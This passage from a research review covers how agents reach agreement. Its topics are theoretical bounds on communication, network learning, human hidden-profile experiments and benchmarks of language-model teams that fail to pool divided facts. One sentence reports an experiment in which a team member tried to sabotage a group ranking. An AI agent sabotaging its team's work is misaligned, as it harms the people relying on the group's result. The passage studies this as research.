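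A message could still be a number with infinitely many decimals, but Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough. The agents keep track of the estimate an outsider would make from hearing only their conversation, and each agent reports only whether its own estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that one. The number of messages still doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but the proven upper bound is 3,072/(δε²), or about three million in the example. Aaronson didn't try to lower this bound.

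Exchanging estimates isn't always the quickest way to reach agreement. Aaronson constructed cases in which each report settles the current disagreement but reveals something that creates a new one of the same size, so the exchange takes almost 1/ε² messages. In these cases, two short messages can replace the whole conversation. Each agent sends one batch of facts, replacing each fact with a random answer with slightly higher probability than the fact before it. Stopping abruptly would leave one large gap between the estimates, while adding randomness gradually leaves many small ones. Disagreement is measured by its square, so ten gaps of 0.1 contribute only a tenth as much as one gap of 1.

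Larger groups need more messages, especially if information has to pass through many agents. For N agents in a network where a message needs at most d steps to get between any two agents, the bound is of order Nd²/(δε²). Up to a constant factor, the bound for ten agents with the same tolerances is 10,000 messages if everyone can talk to everyone, and 250,000 if they form a ring and talk only to their neighbors.

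### Imitating an ideal agent

These bounds count messages but not the computation needed to compose them. If the agents' knowledge consists of 10,000 bits, their prior covers 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, and an exact estimate requires summing over a large share of them. Aaronson therefore also considers agents who can only evaluate the quantity in any given state and draw random states from the probabilities that either agent would have had at the start of the conversation.

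Bounded agents can estimate what an ideal agent would report by averaging over random draws. But an ideal agent's message may depend on whether its estimate is just above or just below a threshold, and no reasonable number of draws will determine which. Aaronson therefore has all agents, even ideal ones, add random noise to their reports, so that a small error makes little difference to the probability of sending any particular message. The noise at most doubles the bound on the number of messages.

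With this change, bounded agents can imitate ideal ones so closely that a referee with unlimited computing power who knew everything the agents know and read their whole conversation could hardly tell the difference. Apart from the work of evaluating and drawing states, the computation doesn't grow with the number of facts the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With both tolerances at 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson calls the procedure "still not practical".

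That doesn't prove that honest agreement needs so much computation. Passing the referee's test is enough to show a good-faith effort, but Aaronson doesn't claim that it is necessary. Without any test, though, agreement would be worthless, since two agents who ignored all their evidence and answered 1/3 to everything would agree without exchanging any messages.

### Many agents and many objectives

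*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the problem to N agents, some human and some AI, who have to agree on M objectives and may start from different priors. An objective here is a function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. According to Nayebi, for some objectives and priors the agents must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever procedure they use and however much computing power they have.

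The factor N² arises because the proof multiplies the number of bits two agents need by the number of pairs. But one broadcast can serve many pairs. Aaronson's lower bound for two agents, also of order log(1/ε), comes from a case in which they must agree on the average of two private numbers. Suppose ten agents each hold a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and want to agree on the average to within 1/1,024. Using 10 bits for each of the 45 pairs would take 450 bits. If every agent instead broadcasts the first ten binary digits of its number, they agree after 100 bits.

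The agents also don't need to broadcast. Nine of them can each send eleven binary digits to the tenth, which sends eleven digits of the average back to each, using 198 bits in total. This total and the broadcast total both grow in proportion to N, so the pairwise argument doesn't establish quadratic growth, though some other problem might require it. Growth in proportion to the number of objectives is better supported, because a thousand unrelated averages take a thousand times as many bits as one.

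Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the published version, keeps the N² bound and also gives a procedure for reaching agreement. The agents first exchange reports until their remaining beliefs could all have come from one common prior, then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's exchange. With D states, this takes on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

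messages. For ten agents, one objective, thirty yes-or-no variables and tolerances of 0.1, each term is about 10¹¹.

The first term reflects how often the agents can learn something. Each of the N agents can narrow down what it considers possible at most D − 1 times, and a report that teaches someone something may take about N messages to arrive. This assumes that agents who disagree always have something to learn from each other, which isn't true of two agents who have no private information and whose priors are 0.9 and 0.1. Each knows what the other will say, so neither learns anything and they still disagree. Without a common prior, then, the agents also need evidence that bears on their disagreement.

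For bounded agents, Nayebi adapts Aaronson's imitation procedure and finds that the time to reach agreement can be exponential in both the number of agents and the number of states. Even with two agents, a common prior, one objective and tolerances of 1/2, the bound is about 10 to the power of 19 trillion steps. The imitation is the demanding part, since two agents who always answer 0.5 are already within 1/2 of each other.

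Nayebi also proves a lower bound for bounded agents who learn about one another's priors by drawing samples. If the priors differ only over a one-in-a-million event, the agents need about a million samples to notice the difference. With rarer events, the number of samples can become exponential in the number of states. However, a one-in-a-million event changes the expected value of an objective between 0 and 1 by at most a millionth. The bound matters when agents must agree about what to do if the event occurs, but much less when they only need similar expected values overall.

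### Calibration instead of a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a calibration condition that agents can check. A forecaster is calibrated if frost comes on 70 per cent of the nights for which it says 0.7, and likewise for its other forecasts. Each day, two forecasters discuss a new case, taking turns to report their forecasts until they are within ε of each other, and then learn the outcome. Each forecaster must be calibrated in every round of the conversation, separately for each report the other has just made. For example, frost must come on 70 per cent of the nights when A said 0.4 and B replied 0.7.

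B's reply then has to improve on A's forecast. On those nights, the average squared error is 0.30 with A's forecast and 0.21 with B's, and the difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.4 and 0.7. Every large disagreement therefore removes a fixed amount of error, and since the error can't fall below zero, large disagreements have to stop. Over enough days, the forecasters agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound, but neither forecaster needs a prior or a model of how the other thinks.

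The condition also takes little computation to meet. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any prediction program into a forecaster that approximately satisfies it, whoever the other party is. Their example is a doctor working with a diagnostic program. The doctor can feel how a patient reacts to touch, while the program has learned from many more patients. If the two name the treatments they would choose instead of exchanging probabilities, they find each other's choice good enough within 1/(εδ) rounds on most days, or 100 rounds when both tolerances are 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on how many outcomes the treatment might have.

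With n forecasters, the bound is 2n/(ε²δ) rounds, or 20,000 for ten forecasters. One central forecaster has to be calibrated with respect to each of the others separately, and the others only with respect to the central one. If everyone rounds reports to one of ten values, the central forecaster has to check 100 combinations of its own report and a partner's for each of nine partners, or 900 in all. Calibration for every combination of all ten reports would require checking ten billion combinations.

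This method requires many similar cases with known outcomes, so it doesn't help agents who face a question once and never learn the answer. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the forecasters have used everything they jointly know. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists this problem among the questions that Aaronson's result leaves open, along with when agents can reach agreement efficiently.

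*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives a condition under which agreement does lead to good forecasts. The condition is that whenever a predictor using both agents' information could reduce the average squared error of a constant forecast by γ, some predictor using only one agent's information can reduce it by at least w(γ). If no such one-agent predictor could improve the agreed forecasts by more than a small amount r on average, the error of the agreed forecasts is within 2w⁻¹(r) of the best joint predictor's. For instance, if one agent can always achieve a quarter of the joint improvement and r is 0.001, the gap is at most 0.008. The barn light fails the condition completely, because knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on.

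### Useful messages without agreement

Agents may make better decisions if they choose their messages for that purpose. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents, Alice and Bob, who each observe something and send messages to a third, Charlie, who then acts. All three want the same outcome. In the barn example, Charlie can work out whether the light is on from two bits, one for each switch.

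Let C be the fewest bits that agents with unlimited computing power must exchange to get the best outcome. Bedaywi and colleagues construct cases in which Alice and Bob immediately agree on the best action, but its expected utility is only 2^(−C/2), where the best possible is 1. For C = 10, that is about 0.03. Agents who keep talking until nothing further could change the agreed action are guaranteed at least that much, but this may take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. With a million possible observations, they could talk for on the order of a million rounds, even though Alice could have fully described her observation in 20 bits.

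Choosing good messages is itself hard. Even if Alice may send only one bit, she has to decide which observations to report as a 1, and with thirty possible observations there are about a billion such rules. Bedaywi and colleagues avoid searching through these rules by sorting each agent's observations into a limited number of classes. They choose the classes so that replacing observations with class averages barely changes the expected reward of any action, over any combination of a set of Alice's observations with a set of Bob's. Alice and Bob then only have to tell Charlie which classes their observations belong to.

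This scheme gets within a chosen margin of the target utility, and a computer can find the classes quickly. It uses more bits than necessary, and the excess can be exponential in C but doesn't depend on the number of observations or actions. Unless P = NP, some such increase is unavoidable, because no fast method can always find a perfect scheme with fewer than 2^(C−2) bits. For C = 10, that is 256 bits instead of 10. The search is fast only relative to the number of possible observations, which is over a billion for a grower who tracks thirty yes-or-no variables.

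### What a neighbour's change of mind implies

An agent in a network has to infer what its neighbours learned from agents it can't see. Hazła and colleagues study agents who share a prior and each get one private signal. In every round, each agent chooses the option it considers most likely, then sees its neighbours' choices.

The first two rounds are easy to work out. Suppose each grower's reading is right 80 per cent of the time, so it changes the odds of frost by a factor of 4. In the first round, all growers follow their own readings. In the second, they each multiply the odds by 4 for every "frost" they saw and divide by 4 for every "no frost".

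The reasoning gets more complicated in the third round. Suppose grower A sees only B, and B sees C and D. B says "frost" in the first two rounds. B would have switched if C and D had both said "no frost", so A can infer that at least one of them had a reading of frost. The probability of this is 0.96 if frost is coming and 0.36 if it isn't, so B's repeated answer multiplies A's odds of frost by 0.96/0.36, or about 2.7. If A's own reading was against frost, it exactly cancels B's reading, and A ends up with a probability of frost of about 0.73.

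Hazła and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general algorithm. The agent lists every combination of signals that the group might have received, works out what everyone would have done under each, and crosses out the combinations that don't match what it saw. With thirty agents and two possible signals, there are over a billion combinations. The time and memory needed grow exponentially with the size of the network.

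No algorithm can be fast on every network unless P = NP, and this difficulty arises as early as the third round. The proof uses vertex covers. On a road map, a vertex cover is a set of junctions that includes at least one end of every road. For maps with n junctions, it is NP-hard to distinguish maps that have a cover of at most 0.85n junctions from maps where every cover has at least 0.999n.

A simplified version of the argument places a hidden agent at each of the 1,000 junctions on a map. Each hidden agent gets a warm reading with probability 1/2 if there will be no frost and 1/1,024 if there will be frost. For every road, a visible agent watches the hidden agents at the road's two ends. A warm reading is strong evidence against frost, and a cold one is only weak evidence for it, so in the second round the visible agent chooses "no frost" if at least one of the two readings was warm. The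 deciding agent sees only the visible agents. If they all choose "no frost", the decider knows that the junctions with warm readings form a vertex cover, but not which junctions they are.

The strength of this evidence against frost depends on the size of the smallest cover, since warm readings are rare when frost is coming. If 850 junctions can cover the map, the observation divides the odds of frost by at most about 2⁸⁵⁰⁰. If every cover needs 999, it divides them by at least 2⁸⁹⁹⁰. If the decider also has other evidence that multiplies the odds of frost by 2⁸⁷⁴⁵, it should be practically certain of frost in the first case and practically certain of no frost in the second. An agent that could always tell which to believe could also solve the vertex cover problem, so even a crude approximation is NP-hard to compute. The same holds if agents report their full probabilities instead of their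 choices.

In 2019 the same four researchers strengthened the result by showing that the problem is PSPACE-hard, again even if the agent only has to distinguish near-certainty of one state from near-certainty of the other. These results concern the worst case, and Hazła and colleagues don't claim that such networks are common.

Some networks make the calculation easy. In a transitive network, an agent sees everyone its neighbours see. It therefore knows everything that went into a neighbour's choice except the neighbour's own signal, so it can work out which signals fit the choice, one neighbour at a time. With thirty neighbours and two possible signals, it keeps a list of 60 possibilities instead of a billion combinations. Hazła and colleagues show that their algorithm takes only polynomial time in such networks. The full elimination method is also manageable if few agents can influence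 the one who decides, directly or through others. Ten such agents with two possible signals each make 1,024 combinations, however large the rest of the group is.

### Simpler rules

Most people presumably update in simpler ways. In a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot analysed in 1974, each agent repeatedly replaces its probability with an average of its own and its neighbours'. This takes almost no computation, and the group usually converges on one number, but that number depends on who talks to whom. Suppose one grower talks to nine others who don't talk to each other, and everyone weights all the opinions they hear, including their own, equally. The central grower then has 36 per cent of the influence on the final number, and each of the others has 7 per cent. If the central grower starts at 0.2 and the rest at 0.8, they converge on 0.59. If they had formed those initial opinions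 by updating from even odds on independent evidence, the correct combined probability would be above 0.9999.

Another simple rule is to treat every choice a neighbour makes as if it rested only on the neighbour's own signal. Manuel Mueller-Frank and Claudia Neri found in 2021 that this rule leads everyone to the best choice in all connected networks only if the situation is highly asymmetric between the two options. Otherwise it fails in networks where some agents are more than four steps apart. For example, twenty growers in a ring might each follow the majority in a group of three, made up of the grower and the two next to them. Two adjacent growers who start with "no frost" then form a majority in both their groups and never change their minds, even if the other eighteen all say "frost". Mueller-Frank and Neri also found rules that work in most networks, but an agent that follows them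 has to treat its neighbours differently according to their positions and change how it updates over time.

In 2020, Wei Li and Xu Tan proposed a compromise in which agents apply Bayes' rule to everything they hear, but each assumes that its neighbours and the links among them make up the whole network. The amount of computation then depends on the number of neighbours, not on the size of the network. Li and Tan proved that these agents learn correctly if the network consists of tightly knit groups connected in a tree, so that information can travel between any two groups by only one route.

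Loops bring back double counting, because an agent who doesn't know about a distant source can't tell when two neighbours are passing on the same evidence from it. In networks with interlinked loops, Li and Tan's agents can settle on the wrong answer no matter how many of them received correct signals. An organisation that can choose who reports to whom could avoid this by keeping its groups small, with few links between them, although a single broken link would then cut off part of the network.

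### When imperfect reasoners disagree

In 2003, the economist Robin Hanson examined whether Aumann's theorem is relevant to "Bayesian wannabes", his name for agents who would like to be ideal Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power to calculate their own posteriors. Under certain assumptions, if two of them knowingly persist in disagreeing about a fact, they must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, such as the average error in one agent's estimates over all possible situations.

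Suppose A puts the probability of frost tonight at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.6, and neither changes their estimate after learning the other's. According to Hanson, their difference can't come only from what each has seen of tonight's weather. They must also disagree about something like whether A's calculations run high on average, and no private reading of tonight's temperature bears on that. Sharing more observations of the weather is therefore unlikely to end the dispute. However, Aaronson points out that Hanson's result doesn't provide a procedure for ending it. The two could agree on every question like the one about A's calculations and still not know how to reach agreement about frost.

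If they have a long enough record, they can at least test the part of their dispute that concerns their own reliability. Suppose frost came on only 62 of the last 100 nights for which A gave it a probability of 0.8. The shortfall from the expected 80 is more than four times what chance would typically produce, so A has a good reason to lower tonight's figure even without new information about the weather.

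## Experiments on pooling divided knowledge

A group can agree without discussing the facts that matter most. Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, decision tasks in which each member's share of the facts is misleading and only the combined facts point to the best option. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the design with three people choosing between two options, A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven favour A and four favour B.

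| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Member 2 | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Member 3 | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| All three together | 7 | 4 |

Each of the three members knows four facts for B and only three for A, so they all start out preferring B. Averaging their opinions can't help, because every opinion favours B. They can discover that A is better only by sharing the facts they know.

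Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83 per cent of them chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member read only two of the best candidate's good points but all four bad points. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate, although together they had all the facts and knew that members might have read different things. Discussion tended to strengthen the initial error. In the 21 groups where every member's facts favoured the same rival, the share of members who preferred that rival rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards.

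In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies spanning 25 years. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, give the effect sizes. The quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how much of its members' unique information it pooled, and at 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on such information. Squaring these correlations shows that the first measure accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in quality and the second for about 6 per cent. How much members reveal therefore seems to matter more than how they divide their time, though correlations alone can't show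 that revealing more caused the better decisions.

### Why people miss the answer

Groups can favour shared facts even if no individual does. Suppose each member of the group in the table mentions 30 per cent of the facts they know, chosen at random. A fact that only one member knows has a 0.3 probability of being mentioned, but for a fact that all three know, the probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. On average, the discussion then includes 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B. If members mention half of what they know, the averages are 3.9 for A and 3.5 for B. The imbalance between shared and unshared facts grows with group size. With six members, the probability is 0.88 for a fact they all know and still 0.3 for a fact only one knows.

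This alone shouldn't mislead someone who counts each fact only once. At 30 per cent, each member hears an average of 1.2 new facts for A and none for B, ending up with 4.2 for A and 4 for B. But people may give more weight to facts they hear repeatedly, an explanation that *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* develops. Forgetting could also contribute. Stasser and Titus collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory. Afterwards, the students in the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read, but no more of its bad points, which other members could have told them.

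Early preferences can keep people from finding the best option even when they hear all the facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave each person a share of the facts and then a written discussion in which a group exchanged all of them. The readers hardly ever found the best option, although nobody had withheld a fact or pressed them to agree. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2010 calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged every fact.

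In experiments from 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt tested the effect of learning other people's preferences. People who didn't know what the others preferred solved 61 per cent of hidden profiles, while those who did know solved 28 per cent. Among face-to-face groups, 40 per cent found the answer if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 per cent if they began with preferences. Exchanging facts first takes no extra time or memory, so much of this failure comes from poor procedure, although most groups failed even with the better order.

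Disagreement can keep a group from settling on a choice too early. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 three-person groups and found that groups did better when their members began with different preferences. Stasser and Titus had expected this too, but in their experiment, groups split between the two inferior candidates did no better than the others. All seven of their groups that overcame a hidden profile began with at least two members who already preferred the best candidate.

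Motives also affect what people reveal. *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality* reports that groups given oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, exchanged more unique facts and made better decisions. Nicholson and colleagues cite another study in which groups that could win money by solving the task outperformed groups that could only avoid losing it. Low motivation and early preferences can both limit the use of a fact, because unmotivated people may not mention it and people who already have a preference may dismiss it when it comes up.

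### Teams of language models

Experimenters have since given hidden profiles to language models, which have no hormones and can keep every fact in their input. Most of the models tested date from 2024 to 2026, and newer ones may do better, as newer models did in the consensus experiments.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one, four agents choose between three places of safety, one of which lies across a bridge. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream will release water in a minute. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts.

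On HiddenBench's three hand-made tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people.

| | Own share of the facts, before discussion | After discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and a third of it for GPT-4.1. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, teams with divided facts were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The best team, of Gemini-2.5-Pro copies, scored 67 per cent, while a single copy with all the facts scored 98 per cent. Li and colleagues had kept most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 solved them easily with all the facts and rarely with only some of them. This selection guaranteed a large gap before discussion, but it doesn't explain why discussion closed so little of it.

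Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, made the same comparison with problems drawn from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem they identified a minimal set of facts, each necessary for the right decision. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when a team had to share these facts than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find the facts in source documents. The second drop is closer to the effect of a resource limit, because these teams also had to do the work of reading.

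A team can fail because its members never share the facts, ignore facts they receive, or combine them wrongly. The experiments can partly separate these causes.

### Facts that are never sent

To find out where teams went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of their tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
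| Structured exchange, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent first states all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that both models could combine the facts once they had them. The example task has only eleven facts, which can be stated in a few sentences. These teams therefore failed because of how they talked, not because they lacked memory or computing power. Talking for longer didn't solve the problem. On the three hand-made tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 11 per cent after five rounds to 23 per cent after fifteen, then fell to 13 per cent after twenty. Telling the agents to share everything raised the score to 47 per cent.

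In the structured exchange, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, for two rounds. Agents didn't have to share everything they knew. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

A question that is too narrow can also keep an agent from sharing facts. In TeamGym's financial problems, a coordinating agent sometimes asked a member who held nearly all the necessary facts about only some of them, and the member left out the rest. Teams whose members took turns did better, and their advantage was about 15 points larger when one member held most of the facts. Broadening the coordinator's questions cut that difference to about 6 points, and only removing the questions eliminated it.

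Agents cannot practically state everything they know when they hold long documents or can send only short messages. In a test on legal problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). Raising the limit to 128 tokens, still a fairly short message, increased success to 78.6 per cent, and raising it to 256 brought no further improvement.

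Agents can exchange fewer bits if one asks a question before the other answers. In November 2026, Chu and Shen tested this in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* with one agent that knew an error code and another that had a manual listing a yes-or-no decision for each code. If the manual's owner doesn't know the code, it has to send the whole list, which takes 64 bits for 64 codes. If the other agent names the code first, the exchange takes six bits for the question and one for the answer. With 64 tokens available, models from the Qwen3.5 family answered 74 out of 100 cases correctly when the manual's owner sent entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the other agent asked first. But when Chu and Shen encoded the list more compactly, it fit into a single message and asking first no longer had an advantage in the cases they sampled, so much of the apparent limit came from the inefficient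 way the list had been written.

Some formats can't carry the necessary information however long the messages are. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally common types, each agent gives a probability of 0.5 that the connectors match, as with the barn light. On a set of 60 similar cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, and sending the specifications gave 60. But in a task with independent sensor readings, multiplying the odds and correcting for the shared evidence gave exactly the right probability in all 32 cases, as the theory predicts.

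A stronger model can't make up for missing facts. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) divided 16 clues to a puzzle among several agents, and a program checked their reports and collected them in one table. Three agents with two clues each got 26 per cent of the answers right. With four clues each they got 96 per cent, and four agents that covered all 16 clues got 100 per cent. The agents with two clues each had at most six different clues between them, so the experiment varied which clues the group had as well as how well it shared them. A small Llama model with the table scored 58 points higher than one almost nine times its size without it. Han found that such procedures lose their advantage when a stronger model can do the same work directly.

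### Facts that are sent and ignored

Teams also fail to use knowledge that a member has plainly stated. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and gave one of them, the expert, the Coast Guard's reasoning. The agents were copies of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 56 per cent more error than the expert's own, and 59 per cent more when the team knew which agent was the expert. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams usually matched their expert once they knew who it was.

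The agents tended to compromise. In a similar task about a crash on the Moon, the expert explained why a heating unit was of little use on the sunlit side, and another agent proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse; in the Moon task, the correlation between compromise and the team's shortfall was 0.55. But compromising also meant that a team member who tried to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

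Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models on five standard benchmarks. The teams scored 6 to 41 per cent below an imaginary team that always adopts a right answer if any member has one, which is a demanding standard. The shortfall was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the imaginary team scored 47.5 per cent, the real team 28 and its best member 29. When the real team knew which member was strongest on each question, it scored 36 per cent, which reduced the shortfall from 41 to 24 per cent and put the team ahead of its best member.

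Letting every agent contribute can make a group's decisions less accurate. In 44 of TeamGym's tax problems, some members had the necessary facts and others had only documents that contained none of them. The agent making the final decision was right 21 per cent of the time when it saw everyone's messages, and 69 per cent of the time when Park and colleagues removed the messages from members without necessary facts and left the rest unchanged. The experiment doesn't establish whether the extra messages did harm because of their length, which would suggest a limit on attention, or because their content was misleading.

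### Facts that are received and wrongly combined

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on calculations using data divided equally among them. Each agent's share stayed the same size, so larger teams had more data in total. For comparison, a single agent received all the data. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. Simple tasks include finding a maximum. In hard tasks, such as sorting, any agent may need data from any other.

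| Portions of data | Simple, one agent | Simple, team | Hard, one agent | Hard, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 60% | 9% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The single agent's decline shows that much of the difficulty comes from the amount of data. The team never did better than the single agent, even though dividing the work should have reduced this difficulty. The average across all tasks for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, fell from 61 per cent in teams of two to 18 per cent in teams of 100.

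Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well enough but can't combine it. Their review of about 300 runs supports this only in part. In 29 per cent of the runs, agents had all the data and still calculated wrongly. In 37 per cent, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent contacted 28 members of a team of 100 and then answered 208, when the correct result was 114. In 30 per cent, the agents gave conflicting answers, and some runs had more than one of these faults. Answering too early is a failure of procedure that a rule about when to stop could prevent, while calculating wrongly from complete data is closer to a limit on reasoning.

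Chu and Shen found a case in which extra computation helped. They sent an agent a complete 1,024-entry manual in compact form. The agent answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 with up to 32,768. A difference of three questions is weak evidence, but nothing else about the task had changed.

Errors also spread from one agent to the next. When Park and colleagues edited recorded discussions to remove statements that relied on another member's earlier mistake, success rose by 1 to 8 points. Adding correct inferences that combined several facts raised it by 6 to 18 points. Both effects depended partly on which model made the final decision.

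### Other remedies

When each member of a group holds different facts, it helps to know who holds which. Pappu and colleagues adapted the student president task so that each agent had the hidden information about one candidate. Teams had 66 per cent more error than the best individual when they didn't know which agent had which information, and 17 per cent more when they did. Each average comes from 30 runs and has a standard error of about 17 points. Nicholson and colleagues list knowing who holds which facts among the remedies that improved both discussion and decisions in human groups, along with requiring the group to rank every option. In their own experiments, groups did better after imagining that their decision had failed and explaining why.

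Artificial disagreement is less dependable. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, human groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict. Nicholson and colleagues report that people who had to argue for an assigned candidate discussed more unshared facts but made no better decisions. When Li and colleagues instructed one of four language-model agents to dissent, GPT-4.1's score rose from 23 to 49 per cent, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 89 to 31 per cent.

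A program can instead adapt the procedure as the discussion develops. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that chooses whether to challenge the leading answer, ask for clarification, request new evidence or call on an agent that has said little. The controller tries each option on a copy of the discussion and scores the result by features such as uncertainty, repetition and new evidence. If its first choice scores too far below the best one, it switches. Across 12 models, this improved accuracy over fixed and unstructured discussion, and teams sometimes beat agents that had all the facts from the start. Testing every option takes more computation. With four agents and four options, each round requires four trial messages and sixteen updated opinions, instead of one message and four opinions.

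Agents can also learn to share. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards that depended only on the team's final decision. On new financial problems, the average score for teams of four rose from 26 to 41 per cent. The improvement came from what the agents told one another. When recorded discussions were given to different decision makers, the trained team's discussions raised the score by about 7 points, while replacing the untrained decision maker with the trained one made almost no difference. A separate training run on contracts had less success with a new kind of document. On 26 problems about company mergers, the trained coordinator questioned every member every time, while the untrained one did so on only 20, but the team's score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent.
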